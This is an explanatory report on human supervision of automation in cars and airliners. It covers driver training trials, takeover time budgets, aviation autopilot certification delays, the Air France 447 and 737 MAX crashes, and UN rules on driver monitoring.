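Airlines first responded to cockpit automation by adding pages to the manual. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, Casner and Hutchins count 342 pages in the 1970 manual for the Boeing 727-200, about 1,500 in a typical 1983 manual for the Boeing 757 and about 2,700 in today's manual for the Airbus A320. Nobody could memorise that much, and researchers and pilots then worked together to decide what a pilot needed to know. They settled on three kinds of knowledge: how the automation works, how people behave when they use it, and how it changes the job.

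Casner and Hutchins propose the same three headings for drivers, with 26 elements in total. They call the list a first attempt and invite others to revise it.

| Subject | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The automation | 11 | Which functions the car has; how to tell which are active; what can block a sensor; a software update can change the car's behaviour |
| The driver | 10 | People overestimate their ability to notice unusual events; they rely on alerts and look at the road less; attention narrows when trouble appears |
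| The driving task | 5 | The car cannot drive itself for any length of time; the driver will probably be held responsible; it helps to decide in advance when to use the automation |

They want drivers to learn things they can act on, not engineering for its own sake. In their own jet training, they had to draw aircraft systems from memory and often failed to see the point. A driver who knows that a mattress on the roof can block the lane-keeping camera, or that mud can disable the radar behind the grille, has a reason to walk around the car before a trip, as pilots do with an aircraft.

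Some drivers lack basic knowledge about their cars. Casner and Hutchins cite a survey in which 20 percent of drivers did not know whether their own car had certain functions. In another survey, 11 percent said they would consider napping, reading a newspaper or watching a film while the car steered itself on a motorway.

For the changed task, Casner and Hutchins borrow a scheme that Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener designed for pilots. It starts with a philosophy, which is a person's reasons for using the automation, and adds policies for particular situations and procedures for carrying them out. As a policy, they advise against using automation when drowsy because it tends to reduce attention further, although a drowsy driver may think it sensible to let the car steer. One useful procedure would be to keep the feet in a set place, because drivers using automation in an experiment they cite tended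 to move their feet away from the brake pedal, and sometimes underneath it.

### Did training make airline crashes rarer?

Casner and Hutchins cite the US crash rate as evidence that this kind of teaching works. The rate stayed flat while advanced autopilots spread, and fell only as airlines added the new research to crew resource management and similar courses. They add that during the fall, in the late 1990s and early 2000s, the automated cockpit changed little, regulations stayed the same, and the supply of pilots did not change abruptly.

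The flat period is fairly good evidence that autopilots alone did not eliminate crashes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training, because airlines changed several other things at about the time the rate fell.

Terrain warnings are probably the strongest rival explanation. The system that the FAA required from 1974 mainly sensed the ground directly beneath the aircraft, so it could give very little warning of a mountain ahead. In the late 1990s, airlines began to fit an enhanced version, which warns much earlier because it compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map. The FAA later required it. This change in equipment and regulation addressed one of the deadliest kinds of crash.

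Airports and aircraft also gained better wind-shear detection in the 1990s. From 1997, a joint programme of the US government and industry worked on the main causes of fatal accidents, while airlines increasingly used routine flight recordings to find problems before they led to a crash. Aircraft became more reliable too. The Flight Safety Foundation describes extremely high reliability as the norm, and this reliability is one reason why accident reports now focus on the crew.

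The dates of the training fit the argument only loosely. United Airlines introduced crew resource management in 1981, and other airlines adopted it during the years when the crash rate was flat. Defenders of the argument can reply that early courses were poor or that new habits take time to spread. The FAA made the training compulsory for airline pilots in the late 1990s, which fits the later fall in crashes better but is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulations did not change.

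The longer record allows even more explanations. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* credits training with much of the fall from 40 fatal accidents per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in recent years. Casner and Hutchins themselves attribute the steep fall of the 1960s to radar and the jet engine. Crashes are also so rare that their timing is hard to interpret. If a hypothetical country averages four fatal crashes a year, chance alone will give it two or fewer in about one year out of four.

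A better test would compare airlines that introduced the training at different times. Researchers could also sort crashes by cause. If training was responsible, crashes in which pilots misunderstood the automation or failed to work together should have fallen faster than those caused by mechanical failure. Casner and Hutchins make neither comparison. Training very likely helped, since it addressed errors that had killed people, but how much it helped cannot be determined from the timing.

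### Trials of driver training

Experiments with drivers can isolate the effect of training. The National Academies' *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education and Outreach* (2025) reviewed 44 studies in which drivers received training on such systems. The training usually explained what a system does, but covered the driver's responsibilities in only 28 percent of cases. About half of the studies used driving simulators, and 19 of the 44 covered Level 3 systems. None focused on professional drivers.

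Zhang, Kim and Brennan ran two experiments for the AAA Foundation, each with 60 people. In the first, everyone learned what the driving automation systems do, how to switch them on and off, and where they fail. One group also answered questions and received feedback, and another also learned about distraction and misplaced trust. In the second, people watched a video or sat in a real car, and in each case either saw a demonstration or practised. In both experiments, participants then drove a simulator through situations the automation could not handle reliably.

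Every kind of training improved knowledge. Feedback helped most in the first experiment, and lessons in a real car helped more than video in the second. No kind of training led to significantly better decisions about when to switch the automation off. Some groups reacted faster or steered better, but not consistently. Every participant had received some training, so these experiments cannot show how untrained drivers would have decided.

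A smaller trial had a more hopeful result. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, divided 36 people who had never used vehicle automation into three groups. One read an owner's manual, one studied a short illustrated summary, and one practised in a simulator. The summary group improved most in understanding the systems' limits. It also used adaptive cruise control 1.45 times as often as the manual group, and lane keeping 1.4 times as often. The researchers interpret this as safer engagement, because the summary group was also more aware of when they had to take over. But more frequent use is not in itself safer, and a trial this small cannot measure crashes.

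Researchers in Japan tested whether a briefing changes how people supervise driving automation. They gave 55 drivers with no experience of Level 2 either minimal instructions, an explanation of the system's capabilities, or an explanation of its limits. After about 15 minutes of automated driving in a simulator, the car in front braked hard and an alert prompted the driver to take over. The median reaction time was 2.1 seconds for the group that learned about capabilities, 2.7 seconds for the group with minimal instructions, and 2.8 seconds for the group that learned about limits, which the researchers had expected to react fastest. Only the difference between the capabilities and limits groups was statistically significant.

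The briefings did not significantly affect how much people's minds wandered. Trust rose in all three groups as the car drove well, and people whose trust rose more tended to report more mind wandering, though the link was weak. Any effect of a few minutes of instruction had to withstand a quarter of an hour in which nothing went wrong, and on real roads such a period could last for months.

Training helps only if drivers use it. Greatbatch and colleagues asked people to drive a Ford Mustang Mach-E along a 107-mile route, telling them that the study was about the car. The researchers provided training materials but did not tell anyone to use them. Some drivers could play short interactive lessons at set points on the route, and more than 80 percent of these drivers completed most or all of the lessons. The other drivers had a video to watch while parked, and everyone had a flip-book. People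 were significantly more likely to report using the interactive lessons than the other materials. The researchers had chosen quiet stretches of road for the lessons, whereas a commercial product would need a way to identify them. They did not test whether anyone drove better afterwards.

### Objections to training drivers

Casner and Hutchins acknowledge research showing that teenagers who took a driver education course crashed about as often as those who did not, a finding that helped to justify dropping such courses from American schools. They reply that confusion about automation is a lack of knowledge, whereas many teenage crashes come from aggressive driving or alcohol. This is reasonable, but the AAA Foundation's experiments also found a gap between what drivers know about automation and how they drive with it. Anyone who proposes a compulsory course should therefore first show that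 it changes how people drive.

A course for buyers would also miss people who rent or borrow a car. Casner and Hutchins recommend teaching ideas that apply across makes, such as the difference between a function that is available and one that is active. They compare the manufacturers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because each depends on its rivals to train people who may later borrow its cars. Lessons built into the car would reach those drivers directly. For each type of training in the trial by Greatbatch and colleagues, between 66 and 74 percent of participants said they would use it in a rental car, though they may have less patience than they expect when collecting a car at an airport.

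Software updates create a similar problem, because they can make a lesson out of date within a week. Airlines train pilots on the differences when they move to a new version of an aircraft. A car could likewise explain a change before the driver next switches the system on, provided the manufacturer kept the explanation short and limited explanations to changes that affect the driver's duties. General lessons would last longer, because the driver still has to watch the road even though an update may allow the car to handle a junction it previously couldn't.

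A harder objection to answer is that people who know about inattention still stop paying attention. Casner and Hutchins concede that reminding drivers of their limits has rarely worked. Professional pilots missed a quarter of their callouts, and the Uber operator in Tempe had completed weeks of training. In San Antonio in 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, struck a stopped car, although its driver knew the system. The UK government's *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems* recommends combining better driver education with clearer displays and systems that monitor the driver.

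Training is more likely to influence decisions that drivers make before their attention drifts. A driver can decide at home not to use the system when tired, and can put their phone in a bag before setting off. Researchers could test this by recording whether trained drivers do these things over several months, instead of quizzing them on the day of the course.

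## How much time there is to take over

Supervisors need time to use any training they have had. People who compare cockpits with cars often say that pilots have minutes to take over, while drivers have seconds. Bigelow (2021) makes this claim cautiously in *Learning by Deadly Example*, writing that pilots "may have considerable time" when automation hands over control, while a driver may face an imminent hazard. Norman makes it more strongly, saying that drivers may have only a fraction of a second.

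Bigelow's own opening example complicates the claim. In the 1972 Eastern Airlines crash near Miami, the crew took about six minutes to realise that anything was wrong besides the landing-gear light. The captain then asked, "Hey, what's happening here?", and the aircraft hit the ground five seconds later. The crew had minutes to notice the problem, but after noticing it they had less time to respond than many drivers get.

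Takeover time is the time from a warning or a visible hazard to the supervisor's first control action. A takeover succeeds only if that action is correct and comes before the time budget runs out.

### The stages of a takeover

The table divides a takeover into five stages, using a stopped car ahead and an autopilot that begins an unwanted descent.

| Stage | Driver | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees the car ahead | Sees the altitude falling or hears an alert |
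| Understanding | Realises that it is stationary and that the automation is not braking | Realises that the descent is a fault, not a planned change |
| Choosing | Decides whether to brake or steer | Decides whether to disconnect the autopilot or change its settings |
| Acting | Moves a foot to the pedal and presses | Presses the disconnect button and raises the nose |
| Vehicle response | Brakes build up force and the car slows | Aircraft stops descending |

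Drivers do not always complete one stage of a takeover before starting the next. *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues) describes physical, visual and mental preparation as happening in parallel, so the slowest of them determines how long preparation takes. A driver who is eating may decide to brake before finding somewhere to put the food. After the first action, the driver watches its effect and makes corrections.

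In an airline crew, one pilot can also hold the aircraft steady while the other works out what has failed, whereas a driver has to do both.

### Calculating a driver's time budget

For a stationary obstacle, the time left for the human is the distance at which the obstacle becomes visible, minus the distance the car needs to stop, divided by the car's speed:

**time left = (sight distance − braking distance) ÷ speed**

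The braking distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. Suppose a stopped car first becomes visible at 160 metres and the approaching car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

| | 45 mph | 71 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in metres per second | 20.1 | 31.7 |
| Braking distance | 29 m | 72 m |
| Distance left before braking must start | 131 m | 88 m |
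| Time left for the driver | 6.5 s | 2.8 s |

The faster car's speed is 58 percent higher, but its driver has less than half as much time to take over, because the car needs more road to stop and covers the remaining road sooner. The sight line and speeds match those of a fatal 2024 crash in Philadelphia involving BlueCruise, whereas the driver in the San Antonio crash had about 12 seconds of clear view.

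The time left has to cover everything from noticing the car to pressing the brake, plus the few tenths of a second that the brakes take to build up force. It also depends on the road surface. If the driver's car could brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the time left would be 5.4 seconds at 45 mph and 1.1 seconds at 71 mph.

At 71 mph, a driver who starts braking hard one second too late to avoid a stopped car still hits it at about 47 mph. Steering can sometimes avoid the collision when braking no longer can, but only if there is clear road to steer into, and the driver needs time to check for it.

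Drivers sometimes have more time. If the car ahead were moving steadily at 45 mph instead of standing still, a driver approaching at 71 mph from the same distance would have about 13 seconds to begin braking. Drivers therefore have seconds to take over, but the number of seconds varies enough to determine whether human supervision can work at all.

### Short time budgets in the cockpit

Pilots also sometimes have only seconds to take over. An airliner approaching a runway at 140 knots on the usual three-degree slope descends about 12 feet per second, so it is 16 seconds from the ground when it passes 200 feet. If the autopilot fails at that height, the pilot has much less than 16 seconds to take over, because the aircraft needs some of the remaining height to recover.

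Regulators have planned for such faults for decades. To get an autopilot approved, a manufacturer has test pilots introduce failures, wait for a set time that represents an airline pilot's delay, and then recover. The current US waiting times are in the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to meet the rules.

| Phase of flight | Assumed delay between recognising the failure and starting to recover |
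|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 seconds |
| Manoeuvring, such as turning | 1 second |
| Approach | 1 second |
| Final phase of landing, for example below 80 feet | None |

These delays start when the pilot recognises the failure. The circular says that recognition should not normally take less than one second for a hardover, a failure that suddenly drives a control to its limit. In cruise, the total time between the failure and the response is therefore at least four seconds.

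In 1968, the FAA's *Automatic Pilot System Approval* reported that earlier approvals had accepted a three-second delay before the pilot took over, counted from when instruments detected the aircraft responding to the fault. Because pilots on ordinary flights have no such instruments, the circular instead counted the delay from when the pilot recognized the fault. It described delays of three seconds in cruise and one second on a low approach as reasonable because operating procedures required at least one pilot to watch the aircraft and the autopilot at all times.

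That justification depends on good monitoring, and the callout and checklist studies show that monitoring often lapses. Regulators' second requirement, which covers what the aircraft does before the pilot responds, provides some protection against this.

### Limiting the damage while the pilot responds

Under the 1968 circular, the forces on the aircraft during the failure and the recovery should normally stay between 0 and 2g (weightlessness and twice normal weight). The aircraft should not exceed its permitted speed or stray dangerously far from its path, and the pilot must be able to recover without a dangerous manoeuvre.

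A later European counterpart, *ACJ 25.1329 Automatic-pilot System*, sets more detailed limits. During the delay and the recovery, the aircraft should not stall or bank more than 60 degrees en route or 30 degrees on final approach. Under this guidance, testers start the delay when a pilot in ordinary service would recognise the need to act, because a test pilot, who expects trouble, might recognise it sooner.

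A manufacturer can meet these limits by restricting how hard the autopilot may move the controls, or by adding a second channel that detects the fault. If neither makes the autopilot safe close to the ground, pilots have to disconnect it at a greater height. For some approaches, the FAA typically sets the minimum height for an autopilot without built-in failure protection at 50 feet or twice the height lost in the worst failure, whichever is greater. For example, if the aircraft would lose 80 feet before the pilot recovered it, the minimum would be 160 feet.

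The tests are less demanding for slow failures, in which the aircraft drifts gradually off its path. Under the 2014 circular, a sideways drift in cruise may go unrecognised "for a significant period of time". The three-second delay begins only after recognition, so it doesn't limit how long a crew may take to notice the drift. At cruising altitude, a slow drift usually does little harm, because air traffic controllers may notice it and the sky around the aircraft is mostly empty.

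### Urgent responses that pilots rehearse

When a crew must act within seconds, designers and airlines try to remove the slowest stages of the response. The collision-avoidance system on an airliner tells the pilots whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, so they don't have to find it or work out which way to go. Pilots are trained to start the manoeuvre within five seconds of the first command, and sooner if the system reverses that command.

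Ground-proximity warnings work similarly. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a report for the FAA, classes responses to both warnings as scripted. The decision was made in advance, so the pilot needs only to recognise the signal and carry out a known action. The report draws on 1979 research that grouped emergencies by predictability. In a predictable emergency, clear signs lead to one known response, which crews can practise until it is immediate. When signs are ambiguous or several things fail together, pilots have to choose between procedures. In an unforeseen emergency, no procedure fits, and pilots must work out a solution from what they know.

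The distinction helps explain why the same pilots can be quick in one emergency and slow in another. In an experiment that Chandra and colleagues review, qualified airline pilots sat in front of a poster of a cockpit while a researcher described the signs of five failures. No indicator light identified the fault. The pilots struggled to identify the causes and choose the right procedures, and they skipped steps or did them in the wrong order. A poster is a poor substitute for an aircraft, but the pilots also didn't have to cope with the noise, motion or fear of a real failure.

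Reports from real flights support this. Two researchers studied 107 reports in which pilots described abnormal events and emergencies, and found that crews usually did well with the kinds they had trained for. But crews handled the situation well in only about a quarter of the reports, partly because training covered few of the emergencies that occurred.

Drivers have a rehearsed response too, since they have braked for obstacles many times. Responding to a stopped car ahead may take little more thought than responding to a collision-avoidance command, provided that the driver sees the car and realises that the automation will not brake. A steering fault on a bend is less familiar, and braking alone may not correct it.

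### Air France 447: minutes were available

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two first officers at the controls. This timeline follows the French investigators' account.

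| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 1 s | One first officer says he has the controls; he soon pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | The other first officer says they have lost the speed readings |
| 46 s | The stall warning, which had sounded briefly at the start, begins again and continues for 54 seconds |
| About 1 min | The aircraft reaches about 38,000 feet, now stalled |
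| About 1 min 40 s | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the ocean, killing all 228 people on board |

The crew noticed the disconnection almost at once. The original fault did little immediate harm because the engines and wings still worked, and the aircraft would have stayed close to level flight if the pilots had roughly kept its existing pitch and power. The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most.

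The pilots never identified the stall. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the first officer who was flying mostly kept raising it. The stall warning added to the confusion because it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to treat as valid, and could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose and the readings became valid again. Neither first officer had trained to handle the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

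The plane crashed more than four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew had only 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. They could still have recovered after that, but the task had become harder. A supervisor's actions in the first few seconds can reduce the time available. The plane was high enough to give the crew the minutes that Norman says pilots may need, but they still did not recover.

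### The 737 MAX: an assumption of four seconds

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which worked while the pilots were flying by hand. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a single sensor at a time, so a wrong reading could make it push the nose down when the aircraft was not close to a stall, then do so again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

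Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after such failures, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Lion Air 610 flew for about 11 minutes. A stall warning began as it left the ground, and other alerts indicated that the pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. For roughly the last six minutes, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times. About a minute before the crash, he gave control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to counter MCAS.

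The correct response was to cut electric power to the stabiliser with two switches. The Lion Air 610 crew did not do this. The day before, another crew had used the switches on the same aircraft, after several minutes of the same fault and with a third pilot in the cockpit. Boeing and the FAA had told airlines about the switches by the time of the Ethiopian flight.

| Time after MCAS first pushed the nose down on Ethiopian 302 | What happened |
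|---|---|
| 0 s | MCAS moves the stabiliser for nine seconds |
| 12 s | The pilots begin to trim the nose back up |
| 20 s | MCAS pushes the nose down again |
| 35 s | The first officer calls for the cut-out switches, and the captain agrees |
| About 1 min 45 s | The first officer tries to turn the trim wheel by hand and reports that it is not working |
| About 3 min 10 s | With power evidently restored, the pilots briefly trim the nose up |
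| 3 min 20 s | MCAS pushes the nose down once more |
| Less than 4 min | The aircraft crashes |

The Ethiopian crew found the right switches in just over half a minute, with a stall warning sounding throughout. By then, the stabiliser was well out of position. The engines were still near take-off power and the aircraft was gaining speed, which made the trim wheel harder to turn.

Boeing's safety analysis had assumed a much faster response. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, traces this assumption to guidance for test flights. An international review of the aircraft's certification found that manufacturers seemed to add the guidance's one-second recognition time to its three-second reaction time and treat the total as the time in which an airline pilot would respond correctly. But a test pilot knows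 which malfunction is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects no malfunction.

The same review found no studies that supported the figures, but it did find evidence against them. In several FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. Airline pilots in the 2013 experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams were also substantially slower than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic.

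Assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds was dangerous mainly because the failure kept getting worse. Each activation moved the stabiliser further unless the pilots had fully reversed the previous one, so a slow or partial response left them with a harder problem. The older autopilot tests allow a delay because they require the aircraft to be recoverable at the end of it. Boeing's analysis kept the assumption of a quick response but did not adequately limit the consequences of a slower one.

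Under a 2020 US law, once the FAA has issued the necessary regulations, a manufacturer seeking approval for a new or modified airliner will have to show that it has used realistic pilot response times, based on tests, analysis or other technical evidence. GAMA wants those tests to use representative pilots in realistic conditions and to include the effect of surprise. No single response time would cover every failure, because it depends on the malfunction, the pilot and what else is happening.

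### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured takeover times in cars far more often than in airliners. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies' 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. At Level 2, the mean was 2.14 seconds.

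| Difference between conditions | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Long instead of short time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s faster |
| Takeover request instead of no request | 0.58 s faster |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone (few studies) | 1.41 s faster |

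The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. They could presumably have taken over sooner but had no reason to hurry. Among the studies that McDonald and colleagues reviewed, takeover time rose by about 0.27 seconds for each extra second of time budget. An average from a relaxed handover therefore does not show how fast a driver could react in an emergency, nor does an emergency average show how much time a driver would want.

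In the motorway example, a driver who took the Level 2 average of 2.14 seconds would have about 0.6 seconds to spare at 71 mph and more than four seconds at 45 mph. The margin at 71 mph is smaller than this suggests, because researchers usually stop timing when the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way, whereas the calculation assumes full braking. Some drivers also take much longer than average, and times varied more in groups with slower averages.

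The experiments probably also overstate how quickly drivers take over. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator expect something to happen. The second takeover was a full second faster than the first, so even one recent rehearsal makes a large difference, and a driver whose car has worked well for months has had no rehearsal.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. This is much shorter than the times measured in simulators. But the takeovers happened during tests of automated cars, where drivers are paid to watch for trouble, so the average suggests how quickly an alert supervisor can respond and may not apply to ordinary owners.

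### How much time designers should allow

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on takeovers at Level 3. Researchers most often give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, but an early experiment with that time budget found that drivers still had low awareness of the situation. Researchers' recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds.

The review divides the time budget into the driver's expected takeover time and a buffer. In the studies with usable figures, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds. The driver uses the buffer to check the traffic, steady the car and complete the manoeuvre. A designer who allowed only enough time for the driver to first touch the pedal would leave out more than two-thirds of the time the researchers considered necessary.

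These averages are only a rough guide, because researchers used different speeds, hazards and definitions of a good takeover. In one experiment, seven seconds was too long at 80 kilometres an hour but suitable at 100 to 130. In another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. If the request comes very early, a driver who can see nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm.

Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to adjust the time budget to the driver and the road. A car might ask the driver to take over earlier if traffic is heavy or the driver is reading. It would have to predict how long that driver will need, but signals of the driver's state of mind are still hard to measure reliably. If a hazard becomes detectable only three seconds before the deadline, even an adaptive system can give the driver no more than three seconds.

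### Reacting before understanding

In an earlier version of the review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) describe a lag between a driver's return to the task and the start of conscious control. If the driver has too little time to understand the scene, they may have to act in a rush. Researchers who record only the first movement of the wheel cannot always tell whether the driver is in conscious control or acting in a rush.

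Norman claims that a driver needs "at least 10 seconds" to notice a problem and understand it. Ten seconds is a plausible estimate of how long a distracted driver needs to understand the road situation again. It is within the range of recommended time budgets and not far above 8.65 seconds, the sum of the average takeover time and buffer. But it is plainly wrong as a minimum for the first control action, since drivers in urgent experiments braked or steered after about two seconds on average. Even for understanding the situation, the evidence does not support "at least", because the time depends on how complex the scene is and how closely the driver was watching beforehand.

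Whether a driver needs to understand the situation before acting depends on the hazard. A driver who sees brake lights ahead can brake and assess the rest of the situation while slowing down. If a lorry is close behind, or the safest course is to change lanes, reacting quickly without looking may cause a different crash. Shorter time budgets are associated with harsher steering and braking, and with more crashes in simulators. Drivers with less time also choose to brake more often, which is sensible if they haven't been able to check the next lane.

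A driver needs a clear view of about 230 metres at 45 mph, or 390 metres at 71 mph, to have ten seconds before braking for a stationary car. Many straight motorways provide this unless a vehicle in front blocks the view.

### When the car asks for help, and when it doesn't

A Level 3 system has to give the driver a way to resume driving. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, was the first international regulation for such a system. It covers automated lane keeping on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and opposing traffic is separated. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130.

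The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the system can predict that the driver will need to take over, for example at an approaching motorway exit, it has to issue the demand early enough for the car to stop safely before that point if the driver does nothing. If the need is unexpected, the demand has to come as soon as the system detects the problem. The system keeps driving in the meantime, and the warning has to become more insistent within four seconds.

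If the driver still does not take over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, slowing down with its hazard lights on until it stops. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting, although a severe failure can require it to start at once. If a collision is imminent, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre rather than leave the braking to the driver.

At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. If it then slows at 4 metres per second squared, the usual maximum for the manoeuvre, it needs another 163 metres to stop. The request therefore has to come more than half a kilometre before a foreseeable limit. Ten seconds is the minimum wait before the car starts the manoeuvre if the driver doesn't respond, and the regulation does not depend on every driver having understood the scene by then. The manoeuvre matters more than the exact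 number of seconds, because it provides a safe fallback if the driver is slower than expected.

A Level 2 car does not have to give several seconds' notice before every failure. It may warn the driver when it detects that it has lost the lane markings or cannot brake hard enough. But as McDonald and colleagues point out, a system with limited sensors may not detect that it is tracking the lane incorrectly. It then keeps steering without issuing a takeover request.

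In a silent failure, the driver's time to take over starts when the hazard becomes visible, whether or not the driver is looking. In the example above, a driver at 71 mph who looks down for two seconds just as the hazard appears has 0.8 seconds left. A takeover request can help only if a separate sensor or piece of software detects what the main system has missed.

### Where the analogy breaks

Pilots sometimes have only seconds to take over, while drivers sometimes have more than ten. The comparison between monitoring an autopilot and supervising driving automation fails specifically when the vehicle can do irreversible harm before an ordinary supervisor has time to respond.

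Aviation's test for an autopilot failure in cruise allows at least four seconds from the failure to the pilot's first action. Suppose a driver takes the same four seconds to brake after a stopped car becomes visible 160 metres ahead. At 45 mph, the driver brakes with 2.5 seconds to spare. At 71 mph, the driver needed to brake 1.2 seconds earlier to stop in time, and even with hard braking the car hits at about 52 mph. Above about 60 mph, with the same sight distance and brakes, a delay that aviation treats as normal is too long for the driver to stop in time.

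A steering fault leaves even less time. A typical car centred in a 12-foot lane has a little under 90 centimetres on each side. If a fault accelerates it sideways at 1 metre per second squared, a gentle swerve, it reaches the lane marking in about 1.3 seconds. After four seconds it would be eight metres off course, more than two lane widths. An aircraft that strayed eight metres in cruise would still be well within its normal path.

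Car makers can limit how sharply the automation steers, much as aircraft makers limit an autopilot's control over the aircraft. They cannot control how close the next vehicle is or how suddenly it appears, but they can restrict the speeds and roads on which the system works. At low speed with a long, clear view, a driver may have as much usable time as a pilot on approach. On a fast road with a short view, even a driver who reacts as quickly as aviation expects of a trained pilot may be too late.

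## Cameras and warnings in place of a second pilot

On a fast road, even a driver who is watching may have only two or three seconds to react, so a driver who has looked away needs a warning at once. In a cockpit, that warning can come from the pilot monitoring. A car instead has a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors, usually a camera aimed at the face, to detect whether the driver is attentive and issues a warning if not.

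### What the sensors measure

The older kind of monitor measures the twisting force, or torque, that the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. If it registers none for a set time, the car prompts the driver to hold the wheel. Torque is weak evidence of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. Some systems also required very little of it. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the driver in a fatal 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, had the Autopilot system on for 37 minutes, during which the sensor registered torque for 25 seconds in total. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, now checks whether a driver can defeat such a sensor by attaching a weight to the wheel.

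Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on certain mapped motorways, uses a camera on top of the steering column to judge whether the driver is paying attention. The camera follows the driver's eyes and head, and software estimates the direction of gaze and assigns it to a zone such as the windscreen, the instruments, the central screen, a side window or the footwell. The system counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windscreen. The estimated direction can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the bottom edge of the windscreen.

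The version of BlueCruise on the 2022 Mustang Mach-E assesses attention by timing how long the driver looks away from the windscreen. After five seconds, the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, where the warning appears, the chime is delayed by another three seconds. If the driver still does not look up, the car gives a continuous sound and an alert that the driver can feel. Finally, it brakes, either to 10 kilometres an hour or to a stop. At any point before the car brakes, looking at the road for 0.2 seconds usually resets the timer.

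### The UN's time limits

UN Regulation 171 sets international rules for Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers the regulation, which took effect in September 2024. The table shows how long a car travelling faster than 10 kilometres an hour may take to respond to a driver who keeps looking away, according to the text as first adopted (UNECE, *UN Regulation No 171*, 2024).

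| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Shown a request to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration as well |
| 8 seconds | Made the request stronger, always with a sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take over the steering immediately |
| 18 seconds | Begun to bring itself to a safe stop |

A car may respond sooner or skip a stage. At 71 mph, it travels about 160 metres in five seconds and about 570 metres in 18 seconds.

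The 2024 text is more lenient about hands off the wheel. A car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver has not looked away. It must strengthen the prompt within another ten seconds, and begin to stop within ten seconds of that. A driver who watches the road could therefore keep their hands off the wheel for up to 30 seconds before the car begins to stop.

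A car that can suggest or start lane changes must be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane on a motorway before it stops. If the car begins more than one such stop because the driver is not engaged, the system must not switch on again until the driver next starts the car.

The original text of UN R171 left its paragraphs on hands-free driving blank. The United Nations (2025) announced that later amendments had become binding on 26 September 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises them as provisions for systems that start manoeuvres themselves, operate without requests for hands on the wheel, or both. A manufacturer can therefore seek approval for a hands-free Level 2 system, but the driver must still watch the road.

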